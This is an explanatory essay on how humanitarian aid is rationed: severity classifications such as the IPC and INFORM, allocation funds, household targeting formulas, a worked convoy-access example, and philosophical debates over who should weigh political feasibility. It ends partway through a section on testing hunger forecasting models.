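# Algorithms in humanitarian triage: political legitimacy and accountability

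## How aid is rationed and where algorithms enter

Humanitarian triage means deciding whom to help first, or at all, when money, food and staff cannot cover every need. The word comes from battlefield medicine, where it means sorting the wounded. Aid agencies choose among countries, then among districts, and finally among households in the same street. To make these choices, they rely on forecasts, severity scores, payout thresholds and household scoring formulas. Most of these tools are simple statistics or structured expert judgement, and only a few use machine learning.

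### The shortage

On 7 December 2026 OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, asked donors for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries during 2027 (Global Issues, *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027*, 2026). OCHA estimates that 234 million people need aid (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027*, 2026). The plan therefore leaves out 86 million people even if donors fund it fully, and in recent years they have fallen far short of that.

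OCHA ranked needs in advance for 2026. In *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, it counted 239 million people in need and planned to help 135 million of them for $33 billion, with 87 million as the immediate priority, at $23 billion. By December agencies had reached 95 million people. Another 31 million with severe needs had received nothing, which OCHA attributed to underfunding and lack of access. Press reports on the same day disagreed about how much of the money had arrived. Al-Monitor's *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) gave 71% and Hürriyet Daily News gave 45%. The figures probably have different denominators, since 71% of the $23 billion tier is about $16 billion and 45% of the full $33 billion is about $15 billion.

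The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states that keeps the official aid statistics, found that its donor members' humanitarian aid fell by 35.8% in 2025, to $15.5 billion. Their total aid fell by 23.1%, to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly drop on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of that drop. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) projects that total aid will fall by a further 5.8% in 2026. The UN's count of humanitarian funding includes more donors, so its totals are higher, but they also fell, from $43.3 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2024 and $20.5 billion in 2025, according to Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025*.

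The number of people "in need" is also somewhat suspect, because it depends on the rule for who is counted. The UN figure fell from 298.9 million in mid-2025 to 239 million in December. Part of that drop came from a narrower definition of humanitarian need, according to a statement by the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid charity, republished as allAfrica's *Millions in Need Will Not Get Aid Unless Global Solidarity Revived*. In Burkina Faso the count for 2026 fell by a quarter, to 4.4 million, which OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* attributes mainly to tighter inclusion criteria. Funding requests can also shrink when needs do not. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had raised only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026 when it lowered its request for 2027 to $7.1 billion, although displacement was still near its record, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks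 $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

### Four principles and three kinds of tool

Aid agencies agree that the most urgent cases should come first. Impartiality, one of four humanitarian principles, requires them to give aid on the basis of need alone, whatever a person's nationality, religion or politics. Of the other three, humanity requires them to relieve suffering wherever they find it, neutrality forbids them to take sides in a conflict, and independence keeps their decisions apart from the political, economic and military aims of governments, including those that fund them. OCHA says it based its 2026 choices on impartiality. To apply the principle, agencies must first measure need, which they do in three ways.

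In structured expert judgement, a group of people follows a written protocol to review the evidence and agree on a rating. Two competent groups may reach different ratings. With a fixed formula, people choose the inputs and weights once, and the same data then always gives the same result, which anyone with a spreadsheet can check. In machine learning, a program fits its own weights to past examples, sometimes so many weights that its builders cannot readily explain why one district ranked above another. Results from a complicated model are therefore harder to contest, because a person can argue with a committee or correct a wrong entry in a formula but finds less to challenge in the model. Many systems combine methods by giving a formula's result to a committee that is free to depart from it.

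### From data to forecast

When the rains fail in a farming district, enumerators ask families what they ate last week, health workers measure children's arms, traders quote grain prices, and satellites record rainfall and vegetation. Ministries, UN agencies and charities collect most of this information, each for its own purposes. For refugees and other displaced people, UNHCR and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, have a joint assessment framework, which mixed teams from the two agencies apply in consultation with field staff (UNHCR, 2023). Nobody has the final say over the data as a whole, but a government that refuses a survey permit, or a donor that stops paying for surveys, can leave the district unassessed.

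The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service, reported that the availability of hunger data was the lowest in a decade. It found that 266 million people in 47 countries faced crisis-level hunger or worse in 2025, down from 296 million in 53 countries the year before. The share of the analysed population facing such hunger rose slightly, from 22.3% to 22.9%, so the lower total probably reflects the shorter list of countries. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reported that funding cuts were weakening the systems that agencies use to find the neediest people.

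The next step is to forecast what will happen to the district. The best-known forecaster is FEWS NET, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the United States has funded for four decades, apart from an interruption in 2025. It usually forecasts by writing a scenario. Analysts first choose the area and period and describe present conditions, for example that grain stores which usually last until March will run out in December. They then state their assumptions about rain, prices, farm wages, conflict and aid, and work out how each would affect a typical household's food and income. They use these household results to assess the district as a whole. Finally, they list events that would invalidate the scenario, such as a second failed season or a sudden outbreak of fighting.

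The published maps show the most likely outcome four and eight months ahead. Eight months gives donors time to plan and send aid before hunger peaks. FEWS NET's own analysts make the final decision on the ratings, which the network describes as "IPC-compatible". According to FEWS NET's *Monitoring & forecasting acute food insecurity for over 40 years*, this means that the analysts follow the protocols of the international hunger classification, but national partners have not necessarily agreed to the result. FEWS NET can therefore publish a rating that a government dislikes, though it cannot present that rating as the country's own.

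Machine learning plays a supporting role in this. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) reports that FEWS NET uses it to clean and standardise data from many sources, and has begun to use language models to search thousands of old reports for links between causes of hunger. Button runs the network's communications and has an obvious interest in the title's conclusion, but one of her examples is persuasive. FEWS NET tried to track East African herds with trained models and satellite images. The images showed no cattle, and it took people who knew livestock to recognise that the satellites passed at noon, when cattle shelter under trees.

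Other groups have built models that predict hunger directly from such data. Two measures of their performance are recall, the share of real crises that a model flags, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that raises an alarm everywhere has perfect recall but is useless for rationing aid.

### Rating severity

The most influential rating in hunger crises is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. West African countries use a closely related system, the Cadre Harmonisé. The IPC relies on group judgement rather than a central formula. In each country, a technical working group, usually with a government chair and members from UN agencies and charities, gathers the evidence for each area and grades its reliability. The group looks at what people eat, what they do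 to get by (such as selling their last ox), how many children are acutely malnourished and how many people die. A reference table gives cut-offs for each phase, but the indicators often suggest different phases. The members therefore weigh them against what they know of harvests, prices and fighting, and decide by consensus what share of people is in each phase.

A simple rule then turns those shares into a colour on the map. An area takes the worst phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. Suppose the group puts 6% of our district in Phase 4 and 15% in Phase 3. The total is 21%, so the district is classified as Phase 3, the level that calls for urgent action. A neighbouring district of 100,000 people, with 5% in Phase 4 and 14% in Phase 3, stays in Phase 2, although 19,000 of its people are in crisis or worse. Small disagreements in the meeting can therefore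 change a district's phase. Statisticians who audited such decisions have found signs of an undercount.

An area qualifies as a famine only if at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Households can reach Phase 5, which the IPC calls "catastrophe" at the household level, well before their area meets these thresholds. When the evidence points to famine, an independent panel of experts called the Famine Review Committee checks whether it supports the classification. A famine classification does not oblige donors to pay or armies to open roads.

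The UN rates hunger together with other needs through the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework, or JIAF, which OCHA coordinates. In each country, specialists in health, water, shelter, protection and other fields hold at least two working sessions and place areas on a five-level scale. If they cannot agree, they can ask for outside experts to help, according to JIAF. The framework has become less automated. Unlike its predecessor, the current version has no mathematical formula for severity across sectors and requires consensus building instead, according to a presentation by the Global Protection Cluster (2023), which brings together agencies that work on protection.

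The INFORM Severity Index, by contrast, is a fixed formula that compares whole crises. It combines the impact of a crisis, the conditions of the people affected and the complexity of the setting where aid workers operate. ACAPS, an independent analysis group in Geneva, collects the data, and the Joint Research Centre maintains the method. The index's makers publish new scores every month. Poljanšek, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *INFORM Severity Index*, call it only one of the sources of information needed to decide on a response.

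### Dividing the money

Each donor government decides for itself how to allocate humanitarian aid, but several use the same severity data. The European Commission's aid department has used the INFORM index in its allocation method since 2020. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, allocates its yearly humanitarian budget with the help of an index of nine indicators, six of which rest on estimates of how many people live at the higher severity levels. Sida's analysts check those estimates against other sources first. The common scale improves transparency and comparability, as Poljanšek and colleagues say, but the accounts they print come from the users themselves and include no test of whether money ended up in better places. Sharing a scale also means that a badly wrong field estimate can enter both the Commission's and Sida's calculations at the same time.

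The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) combines a formula with human judgment when it allocates money to crises that donors have neglected. Its secretariat ranks countries with an index of risk and vulnerability, one-third of which comes from the INFORM score. The staff then consult aid agencies, consider factors the index leaves out and draft recommendations for the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior aid official, who makes the decision. CERF (2025) breaks every allocation into four questions: whether the situation fits the fund's mandate, whether to pay, whether the proposed use meets the criteria, and how much to give. Only UN agencies can receive the money, though they may pass some of it to charities (InterAction, *UN Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms*, 2026). Early in 2025, CERF allocated $112 million to ten countries in this way, a small sum compared with total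 humanitarian funding.

The cuts of 2025 forced much harsher triage within countries. In March, the Emergency Relief Coordinator told every UN country operation to cut its plan down to the most urgent part, starting from areas at severity 4 and 5 on the JIAF scale and keeping the activities that save lives. OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025) reports that this exercise and a parallel one for refugee plans reduced the number of people to be reached first from 178.7 million to 114.4 million. Local leaders could add areas and activities, so the severity level was a default that someone had to argue against. An NGO statement on ReliefWeb about the following year's even tighter plan welcomed the evidence behind such choices but warned that "we have reached the limits of 'severity of need'".

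Anticipatory action avoids arguments over funding during a crisis. Agencies agree on a plan and its financing in advance, then release the money when a forecast crosses a set threshold, called a trigger, before the worst of the shock. In April 2025 a drought forecast for Afghanistan crossed such a threshold, and CERF paid out $6.75 million while a separate fund for Afghanistan paid $10 million. The people who negotiated the threshold had made the final decision months before the drought. But they could not remove basis risk, the chance that a trigger fails to match real losses, so that money is not released when people need it or is released when they do not.

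### Households, delivery and complaints

Suppose that money reaches our district and covers one family in three. The agency in charge, or a government ministry if the aid runs through a state welfare programme, now has to choose the families. It may ask village committees to name the poorest. It may take everyone in a category, such as households with small children. Or it may use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits that are easy to observe. To build one, surveyors measure consumption in full for a sample of households, and a statistician finds the weights that best link it to things like family size, roofing and livestock. Every other household then gets a score from those weights:

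estimated consumption = a + b₁ × (family size) + b₂ × (metal roof) + b₃ × (goats) + …

Families whose estimate falls below a cut-off receive aid. The budget often sets the cut-off.

Two error rates describe the result. Exclusion error is the share of people qualifying by need who are left out, and inclusion error is the share of people selected who do not qualify. Suppose 300 of 1,000 families are poor and there is money for 300. If the formula selects 200 poor families and 100 others, both errors are 33%. With half the budget, a perfect formula would select 150 poor families and nobody else, so inclusion error would fall to zero but exclusion error would rise to 50%. A high exclusion error may therefore come from the formula or from the shortage, and a critic of targeting needs to know which.

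Delivery brings in people who were not at any of the earlier meetings. WFP, the Red Cross or a local charity may hold the list and the cash, but a governor, a militia or a border official can stop the truck, so whoever controls the road often has the final say. Hürriyet Daily News reported that attacks killed at least 117 aid workers in the first eleven months of 2026.

A family that believes it was wrongly left out can usually call a hotline or go to a complaints desk, both typically run by the agency that made the list. The agency can correct a wrong entry, such as a record that still counts a goat that died last year. It has much less power over the weights, the cut-off or the size of the budget, which are set by people higher up. OCHA acknowledges that affected people should shape these choices, and it made checking aid against their stated priorities a collective goal for 2026. When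 plans were sharply reduced in 2025, however, planners relied mainly on consultations held for the original plans, before anyone knew how much would be cut. OCHA explains that they did this to avoid rushed consultations.

### Legitimacy, accountability and political feasibility

Disputes about this chain tend to run together three ideas that come apart in practice.

Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to make a decision, and in the sociological sense it is people's belief that the decision-maker has that right. A government that chairs an IPC working group has a good legal claim to classify its own districts, but families who fled its army may distrust the result entirely.

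Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence or a remedy. A hotline operator offers accountability if they can tell a mother why her family is off the list and pass her case to someone able to put the family back on, but not if they only log the call.

Political feasibility is the chance that those who can block, fund or divert an aid operation will let it work. If a militia has turned back the last four convoys to a valley, a fifth convoy is unlikely to get through, whatever the valley's rating.

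Need and feasibility can affect a ranking in opposite ways. In the INFORM formula, difficult conditions for aid workers raise a crisis's severity score, so a besieged valley moves up the list. A planner who expects a convoy to the valley to fail has a reason to move the valley down and send the trucks somewhere they will get through.

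## Arguments about who should weigh political feasibility

Suppose that an aid agency has one stock of rations and two hungry districts. If the food arrives, it will avert 500 deaths in district A or 200 in district B. A militia controls the road to A, and the agency's logistics staff give a convoy a 30% chance of getting through. They put the chance for B at 90%. Multiplying the two figures for each district gives the expected number of deaths averted:

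A: 500 × 0.3 = 150

B: 200 × 0.9 = 180

On these numbers the food should go to B, although it could save two and a half times as many people in A. The result depends on the estimated 0.3 chance of a convoy reaching A. The districts tie when 500 × p = 180, or p = 0.36, and at any higher chance the food should go to A. Nobody can forecast what a militia will do that precisely. If three of the last ten convoys got through, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and even that assumes the commander keeps behaving as he has. Two honest analysts could estimate 0.3 and 0.4 and send the food to different districts, so a disputed political estimate would decide who gets it.

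The chance of reaching A can also change. If a week of talks with the commander would raise it to 0.4, a convoy to A would then avert 200 deaths on average, 20 more than one to B. But a planner who treats 0.3 as fixed sees no reason to open talks. The arithmetic also holds only if a failed convoy loses its cargo. If the militia instead turns the trucks back and the food returns in time to feed B, the agency can try A first and B second, averting an expected 150 + 0.7 × 180 = 276 deaths. The reverse order averts only 180 + 0.1 × 150 = 195.

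Worse, counting feasibility this way rewards people who obstruct aid. Suppose the true chance is 0.4, and the commander wants the food in B, where his supporters live. He turns back a few more convoys, the logistics staff lower their estimate to 0.3, and the food goes to B. A government that wants to starve a rebellious district can do the same by delaying permits. Other armed groups may notice that this worked and copy it, and the 150 and the 180 don't include the deaths that would result.

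The four main candidates for weighing political feasibility are the people who build the model, the government of the affected country, the people who depend on the food aid, and officials who receive an estimate of need that excludes political factors.

### Analysts report need, officials weigh the politics

On this view, the analysts publish only the figures 500 and 200. A minister in a donor country, or the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, then decides whether to gamble on A and explains the decision in public.

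The obvious argument against aid agencies weighing political feasibility is the principle of impartiality, but there is also a practical one. *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism* (Van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou, 2020) describes humanity and impartiality as the goals of classical humanitarian work, and neutrality and independence as the means of getting access in highly politicised places. If that is right, an agency known for calculating political odds could reduce its own chances of access, because commanders would start to see its assessments as moves in the conflict.

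A separate need figure also keeps the obstruction visible. If the minister chooses B, everyone can still see that 500 people in A will die without food, and diplomats can cite that number to the commander. If the analysts publish only 150 and 180, A looks less needy than B, and readers can't see the effect of the roadblock.

The case for having officials weigh political feasibility depends largely on whether they do so openly, and they may prefer to leave it to a score. *Delegation and accountability* (2011), a formal model of politicians who choose whether to delegate a decision, identifies conditions under which delegating gives them a plausible deniability that they lack when they decide themselves. In some of these cases, voters do better if legislators have less freedom to delegate. The model is about elections rather than aid, but a minister who can point to a ranking has much the same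 deniability.

A more basic difficulty is that analysts may be unable to report even the level of need without making value judgements. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) gives the classic argument, known as the argument from inductive risk. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we rightly demand much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

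Analysts face the same decision when they judge whether a district is in famine. Suppose that missing a famine is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. To minimise expected harm, analysts should then raise the alarm once the probability of famine passes 10%, because a one-in-ten chance of the larger harm balances a nine-in-ten chance of the smaller. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. A panel that waits for solid mortality surveys where fighting prevents them has in effect chosen a high threshold, whether or not its members see this as an ethical choice.

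Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave other people to act on those probabilities. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that had passed tests on a sample. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and a scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" which use to have in mind. Similarly, one hunger estimate may serve both a donor choosing between countries and a charity deciding whether to evacuate its staff. On Jeffrey's advice, analysts would report a 40% probability of famine in A, and each user would apply their own threshold.

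Rudner had already considered this reply. A scientist who reports that the probability is 40% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 40%, and could be wrong about that too. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to Rudner on different grounds. He held that values belong in decisions about how to act, and that a scientist, as a scientist, only has to decide what to believe. Heather Douglas revived the argument from inductive risk half a century later. According to *Inductive Risk*, a survey of the debate, she holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set their burdens of proof accordingly.

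Rudner's rejoinder seems right about the daily work of hunger analysis. Before analysts can estimate a probability, they have to decide whether a survey of 80 families in one camp can stand for a whole district, and whether a month without reported deaths means that nobody died or only that deaths went unrecorded. Stricter standards of evidence reduce the risk of a false alarm but make a missed famine more likely. The IPC also requires its analysts to name a phase, which is the kind of yes-or-no acceptance that Jeffrey wanted scientists to avoid.

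Still, his advice makes the problem much smaller. An analyst who reports "300 to 700 deaths, most likely 500" leaves more of the judgement to the official than one who reports only "famine". The values that remain in a need estimate concern how bad each kind of error would be, which gives analysts no reason to guess what a militia commander will do. Analysts can therefore leave out the 0.3, even though they cannot keep values out altogether. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. In this field, that would mean publishing the standard of proof along with the finding.

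### Feasibility inside the model

The case for including feasibility is that food rotting at a roadblock saves nobody. An agency that ignores the chance of delivery sends the rations to A and, if the estimates are right, averts 30 fewer deaths on average than it could. The calculation uses a standard rule from decision theory, which Jeffrey sets out as the Bayes criterion. For each action, the agency multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its degree of belief that the outcome will happen and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the largest total. Anyone who rejects the rule here needs a reason to accept the extra deaths.

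Recording the estimates also lets the agency check them. Planners guess at access with or without a model, but nobody can check a guess that was never written down. After a hundred convoys, the agency can see whether those it gave a 30% chance of getting through did so about 30% of the time.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein would accept part of this. According to its publisher's description, *Between Samaritans and States*, her book on the ethics of international aid organisations, argues that they must regularly make deep moral compromises and should choose among them mainly by overall consequences. It also argues that they should interpret consequences broadly, including those that don't suit a precise cost-benefit analysis. This could change the choice between A and B. Suppose that giving way at this roadblock encourages others, and 40 more people later die as a result. The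 total for B then falls from 180 to 140, below the total for A. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 40, 4 or 400. A modeller must either invent a number for the effect or leave it out, which amounts to setting it at zero.

The tie point of 36% is more useful to a decision-maker than the ranking, and it can be calculated from the two need figures and the 90% for B, without an estimate for A. An official can then ask whether a convoy to A has a better than 36% chance of success, with or without talks, and whether there are reasons to try even at worse odds. A diplomat, a driver from the district and an analyst may each have something to say about these questions.

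### Which obstacles are facts

"Feasibility" covers at least four different obstacles, of which physical access is the easiest to model. An engineer can inspect a bridge to determine whether it will carry a loaded truck, and the answer does not depend on what anyone wants. Planners can treat a flooded road as a fact, though they should also ask what a repair would cost.

Security involves both facts and choices. Past attacks on a road give some basis for a forecast, although an armed group, unlike a flood, can react to what the agency does. How much danger the agency may ask its drivers to accept is a moral decision that belongs to its leadership. If the agency records that decision only as a low "access score", the people of A may never learn that somebody judged the trip too dangerous, or who made that judgment.

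When aid needs the host government's consent, access depends on a minister's decision to grant or refuse a permit. Logistics staff can reasonably forecast a refusal so that they can store food on the accessible side of the line. But if that forecast feeds directly into a ranking, the minister's decision appears as a characteristic of the district. The agency should report it as a refusal and give the ministry and date.

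Donor willingness has the weakest case for inclusion in the model, at least when the donor is the one using the results. Suppose a donor dislikes whoever governs an area, and the modeller lowers that area's score as a result. If the donor then uses the score to decide what to fund, it gets its own preference back as a technical finding. A small charity deciding where to open an office, however, would be foolish to ignore the same donor's reluctance, because it can only predict the donor's decision, not make it. A model builder therefore needs to know who will use the ranking, and to leave out whatever that user has the power to decide.

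### The host state decides

Both districts lie in one state, and its government has the best formal claim to choose between them. The main text supporting this claim is UN General Assembly resolution 46/182, *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, which member states adopted without a vote in December 1991. It is a recommendation, and binding duties come from other law. Under its guiding principles, aid "should be provided with the consent of the affected country" and in principle after that country has appealed for it. The principles also give the affected state the primary role in starting, organising, coordinating and carrying out aid within its borders.

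There are also political arguments for this position. The government will still be there after the aid agencies leave, and in some countries voters can remove it, which they cannot do to a foreign charity. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, point out that no representatives of the world's population delegated power to non-governmental organisations. When a charity takes over food allocation, people may also lose the habit of holding the government responsible for it. Finally, requiring consent gives weak countries some protection against powerful ones that would use relief as a pretext for interfering.

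But the resolution does not give governments full control. Its guiding principles also include humanity, neutrality and impartiality (the Assembly added independence in 2004, according to INEE's *Humanitarian principles*), so a government cannot cite the text as permission to feed loyal districts first. The Assembly called on states with people in need to facilitate the work of impartial aid organisations. It also wanted early-warning information to reach all interested governments "in an unrestricted and timely manner", which leaves the host government no right to keep A's hunger secret. This matters because governments have contested famine findings about their own territory. The Assembly gave the UN's relief coordinator the task of securing access, through negotiation if necessary, by obtaining the consent of "all parties concerned", which in a civil war would include the militia commander.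 It evidently expected a named official to change the 0.3.

The moral objection is that some governments have no right to make the choice. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject the idea that an international institution is legitimate simply because states have consented to it. Many states systematically violate their citizens' human rights, so they lack legitimacy themselves and cannot confer it on an institution. Requiring every state's consent in order to protect weak states would give tyrannies a veto. Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that the requirement would protect weak states much, since these states are a majority in multilateral bodies and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside them.

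They had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, and it does not follow that an aid agency may drive its trucks across a border without permission. An agency can need a government's consent to deliver food without being obliged to let that government choose who gets fed. If the host government allows access to B but not A, the agency may well go to B, but it has yielded to a refusal and should not describe the result as allocation by need.

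### The affected people decide

The democratic alternative starts from the all-affected principle, which is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, adopts a version in which only effects on basic interests count, and people should have influence roughly in proportion to those effects. A mother in district A would then have a far stronger claim to influence than a foreign taxpayer who contributed a few cents to the convoy.

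Part of the case for letting people in A weigh feasibility is their knowledge. Grant and Keohane trace participatory ideas of accountability to the belief that nobody else can both know and care for your interests as well as you do. People in A may know which checkpoint takes bribes, or that food moves safely at night in small loads, so they may have a better estimate than 0.3. They will also live with the consequences if fighters follow the convoy into town.

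But the people of B are affected too, and they want the opposite result. A simple vote favours the district with more inhabitants, whatever its need. Weighting votes by what each person stands to lose would again require analysts, this time to measure those stakes. It is also unclear who speaks for A, since its "community leaders" may owe their positions to the militia. And in world politics it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane note that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Rubenstein's restriction to basic interests excludes the petrol buyer but not the people of district C, who would have received the rations if neither A nor B had.

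Rubenstein herself has doubts about inclusion. Aid organisations have tried surveys, listening sessions, local ombudspersons and complaints desks. She thinks these have helped somewhat, though complaints systems sometimes go unused because they require people to read and write. Her larger worry is that inclusion does not explain why a foreign organisation is making the decision at all. The all-affected principle also implies that people who are not significantly affected should have no say. On that reading, a Western charity should not choose between A and B unless it legitimately represents the people there; otherwise, local organisations run by affected people should replace it.

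She does not fully accept that conclusion, because charities and their donors may have helped to cause the crisis, or may have skills and money that others lack. Staying out would excuse them too easily. But they cannot help without also exercising power, a conflict she calls the involvement/influence dilemma. Even a charity that hands all its money to local groups has to choose the groups, and others will change themselves to please it. She also criticises the principle for disregarding the past. If the road to A is bad because the government neglected the district for decades, under the principle that history does not affect who gets a say now, though it may explain much of the 0.3.

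Software that infers people's preferences is a poor substitute for consulting them. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, warn that such systems can create an appearance of participation, while genuine consultation allows people to disagree and to challenge the categories in use. They also think local data collection and workshops are not enough if outsiders still decide which model to use, how much risk to tolerate, and who answers for the results. Risk tolerance is probably the best subject to start consulting people on. Residents of A and B are unlikely to agree on where one convoy should go, but they might well agree on how much worse it is to miss a famine than to raise a false alarm, if they are asked before anyone knows which district will be short of food. Analysts already need that judgement, and at present they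 mostly make it themselves.

### Answering to people who cannot punish

Families who lose out may want to know why, whoever made the choice. Accountability, as Grant and Keohane use the word, works after the fact, though fear of a sanction can restrain people beforehand. The host government's power to refuse a permit is a check on the agency, but a veto is not accountability in this sense, and it gives nobody in A a way to make the agency answer for choosing B.

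Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who is entitled to an answer from a decision-maker. The delegation model gives that right to those who entrusted the decision-maker with power, and the participation model gives it to those whom the decision affects. The official who sent the food to B may do very well under the delegation model, because the parliament that paid for the rations sees that they arrived and that no trucks were lost. But the official also owes A an explanation under the participation model. Demands for "more accountability" can therefore make things worse if they strengthen only accountability to the donor. Buchanan and Keohane cite the World Bank as an example of an institution that has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries. That accountability does not ensure that anyone considers the interests of the people the bank's rules affect.

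The delegation model still leaves room for independence. Grant and Keohane distinguish agents, who should do what their employer wants, from trustees, who have discretion to carry out the duties of an office. Judges are trustees, and one of their duties is to refuse when the people who appointed them want the law bent. An analyst whom a donor pays to measure hunger is in a similar position. Donors may fairly dismiss the analyst for careless work, but not for finding a famine when it is politically inconvenient.

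Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding power to account in world politics: through superiors within an organisation, supervising states, funders, courts, markets, peer organisations and public reputation. The families in A control almost none of them. Rubenstein takes up this problem in *Accountability in an unequal world*. On the standard model, the weak cannot hold the strong accountable because they cannot sanction them. Since inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, she proposes a second-best arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts in place of the people who lack the power. A parliamentary committee, a newspaper or a diaspora association could demand reasons from the agency on behalf of A and penalise it for bad ones. Rubenstein considers this usually inferior to the standard kind. One reason is that the families did not choose their surrogate and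 cannot dismiss one who loses interest.

Sanctions may not be the only route to accountability. PRIO's *Broadening the Concept of Humanitarian Accountability*, a commentary from the Oslo peace research institute, describes accountability that grows out of long relationships, in which aid workers and local people negotiate what they expect of each other. Its example is Ayn el-Hilweh, Lebanon's biggest Palestinian refugee camp, where UN agencies, political parties, religious groups and youth movements provide aid. Such accountability is plausible in a camp that dates from 1948, but aid workers who reach a district only once, or never, have no long relationship with its people to draw on.

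In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, Rubenstein proposes judging aid organisations by whether they misuse their power. Critics often ask who elected these organisations, but Rubenstein calls it beside the point that no one elected Oxfam. Buchanan and Keohane have a fuller test for global institutions, the Complex Standard. Democratic states that respect rights should continue to consent to the institution. It should not persist in violating basic human rights, it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and it should act in line with its stated goals and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to dispute the terms of its accountability.

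Buchanan and Keohane wrote for bodies that issue rules to states, so the test fits the UN's relief system better than it fits a charity with six trucks. Their requirement that an institution's conduct match its stated goals is relevant to A and B. Their example of failure is the Oil-for-Food Programme of the 1990s, which let Iraq sell oil under UN sanctions to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. An agency that claims to act on need alone but quietly marks A down for political reasons is far less corrupt, yet it fails the same requirement.

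Buchanan and Keohane emphasize openness because surrogates can do little without information. If an institution persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it, the outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. Buchanan and Keohane consider this a strong presumption but let good reasons override it, because openness has drawbacks. Negotiators who bargain in public, for example, tend to posture. In A's case, publishing the 0.3 and the tie point of 0.36 during the talks would show the commander roughly how much obstruction it takes to move the food. The agency could reasonably publish the need figures at once and hold back the delivery estimate until the talks end. It should then release the estimate, the evidence behind it and the name of the official who acted on it.

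## How well hunger forecasting models perform on past crises

The need figures in the convoy example, 500 deaths in one district and 200 in the other, would have to come from a forecast. Researchers have built many statistical forecasting models and tested nearly all of them on crises that had already happened. The best models are fairly good at predicting which districts will be in crisis in three months, especially in countries where crisis is common. They are much weaker at predicting a crisis in a country that rarely has one, or a worsening from crisis to emergency, which are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

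### Training and testing a model

A forecasting model starts with a table in which each row is one district in one month. The columns hold what someone could have known at the time: food prices, rainfall over the past year, how green the fields looked in satellite images, the number of battles, and perhaps the share of local news stories that mentioned drought. The last column, the target, holds the outcome to be predicted, such as whether the district was in IPC Phase 3 or worse three months later. Other models predict the share of households with a poor food consumption score, which WFP calculates from the variety, frequency and nutritional value of what a family ate in the past seven days.

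Most of these models are built from decision trees. A tree sorts the rows with yes-or-no questions (are food prices far above normal for the season? did rainfall drop below a certain level?) until each group contains fairly similar cases, and records how often that group ended in crisis. A single tree is crude, so a random forest averages hundreds of them, each grown on a different random sample of the rows. Gradient boosting, of which XGBoost is the best-known version, grows trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. For a new district, the program runs the data through the trees and estimates the chance of a crisis as a number such as 0.35.

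To test the model, its builders withhold some rows of data from training. If they chose those rows at random, the model could train on March and May of a drought and then be tested on April, which would make it look better at forecasting than it is. A fair test uses only earlier months to predict later ones. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026), Machefer, Ronco and colleagues trained their models on all months up to a given date, predicted the next four, added those four to the training data and repeated the process. They tuned the models' settings only on months before the ones being tested.

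The model's score then needs to be compared with a baseline, usually persistence, which assumes that a district will stay in its latest known phase. Hunger changes slowly, so this assumption is often right. A model that cannot improve on it is no use to anyone who already has the latest map.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Suppose a model covers 1,000 district-months, 50 of which turn out to be crises. Its recall is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. Its false alarm rate is 10%, so it also flags 95 of the 950 district-months without a crisis. Of its 135 alarms, 40 are correct, a precision of about 30%.

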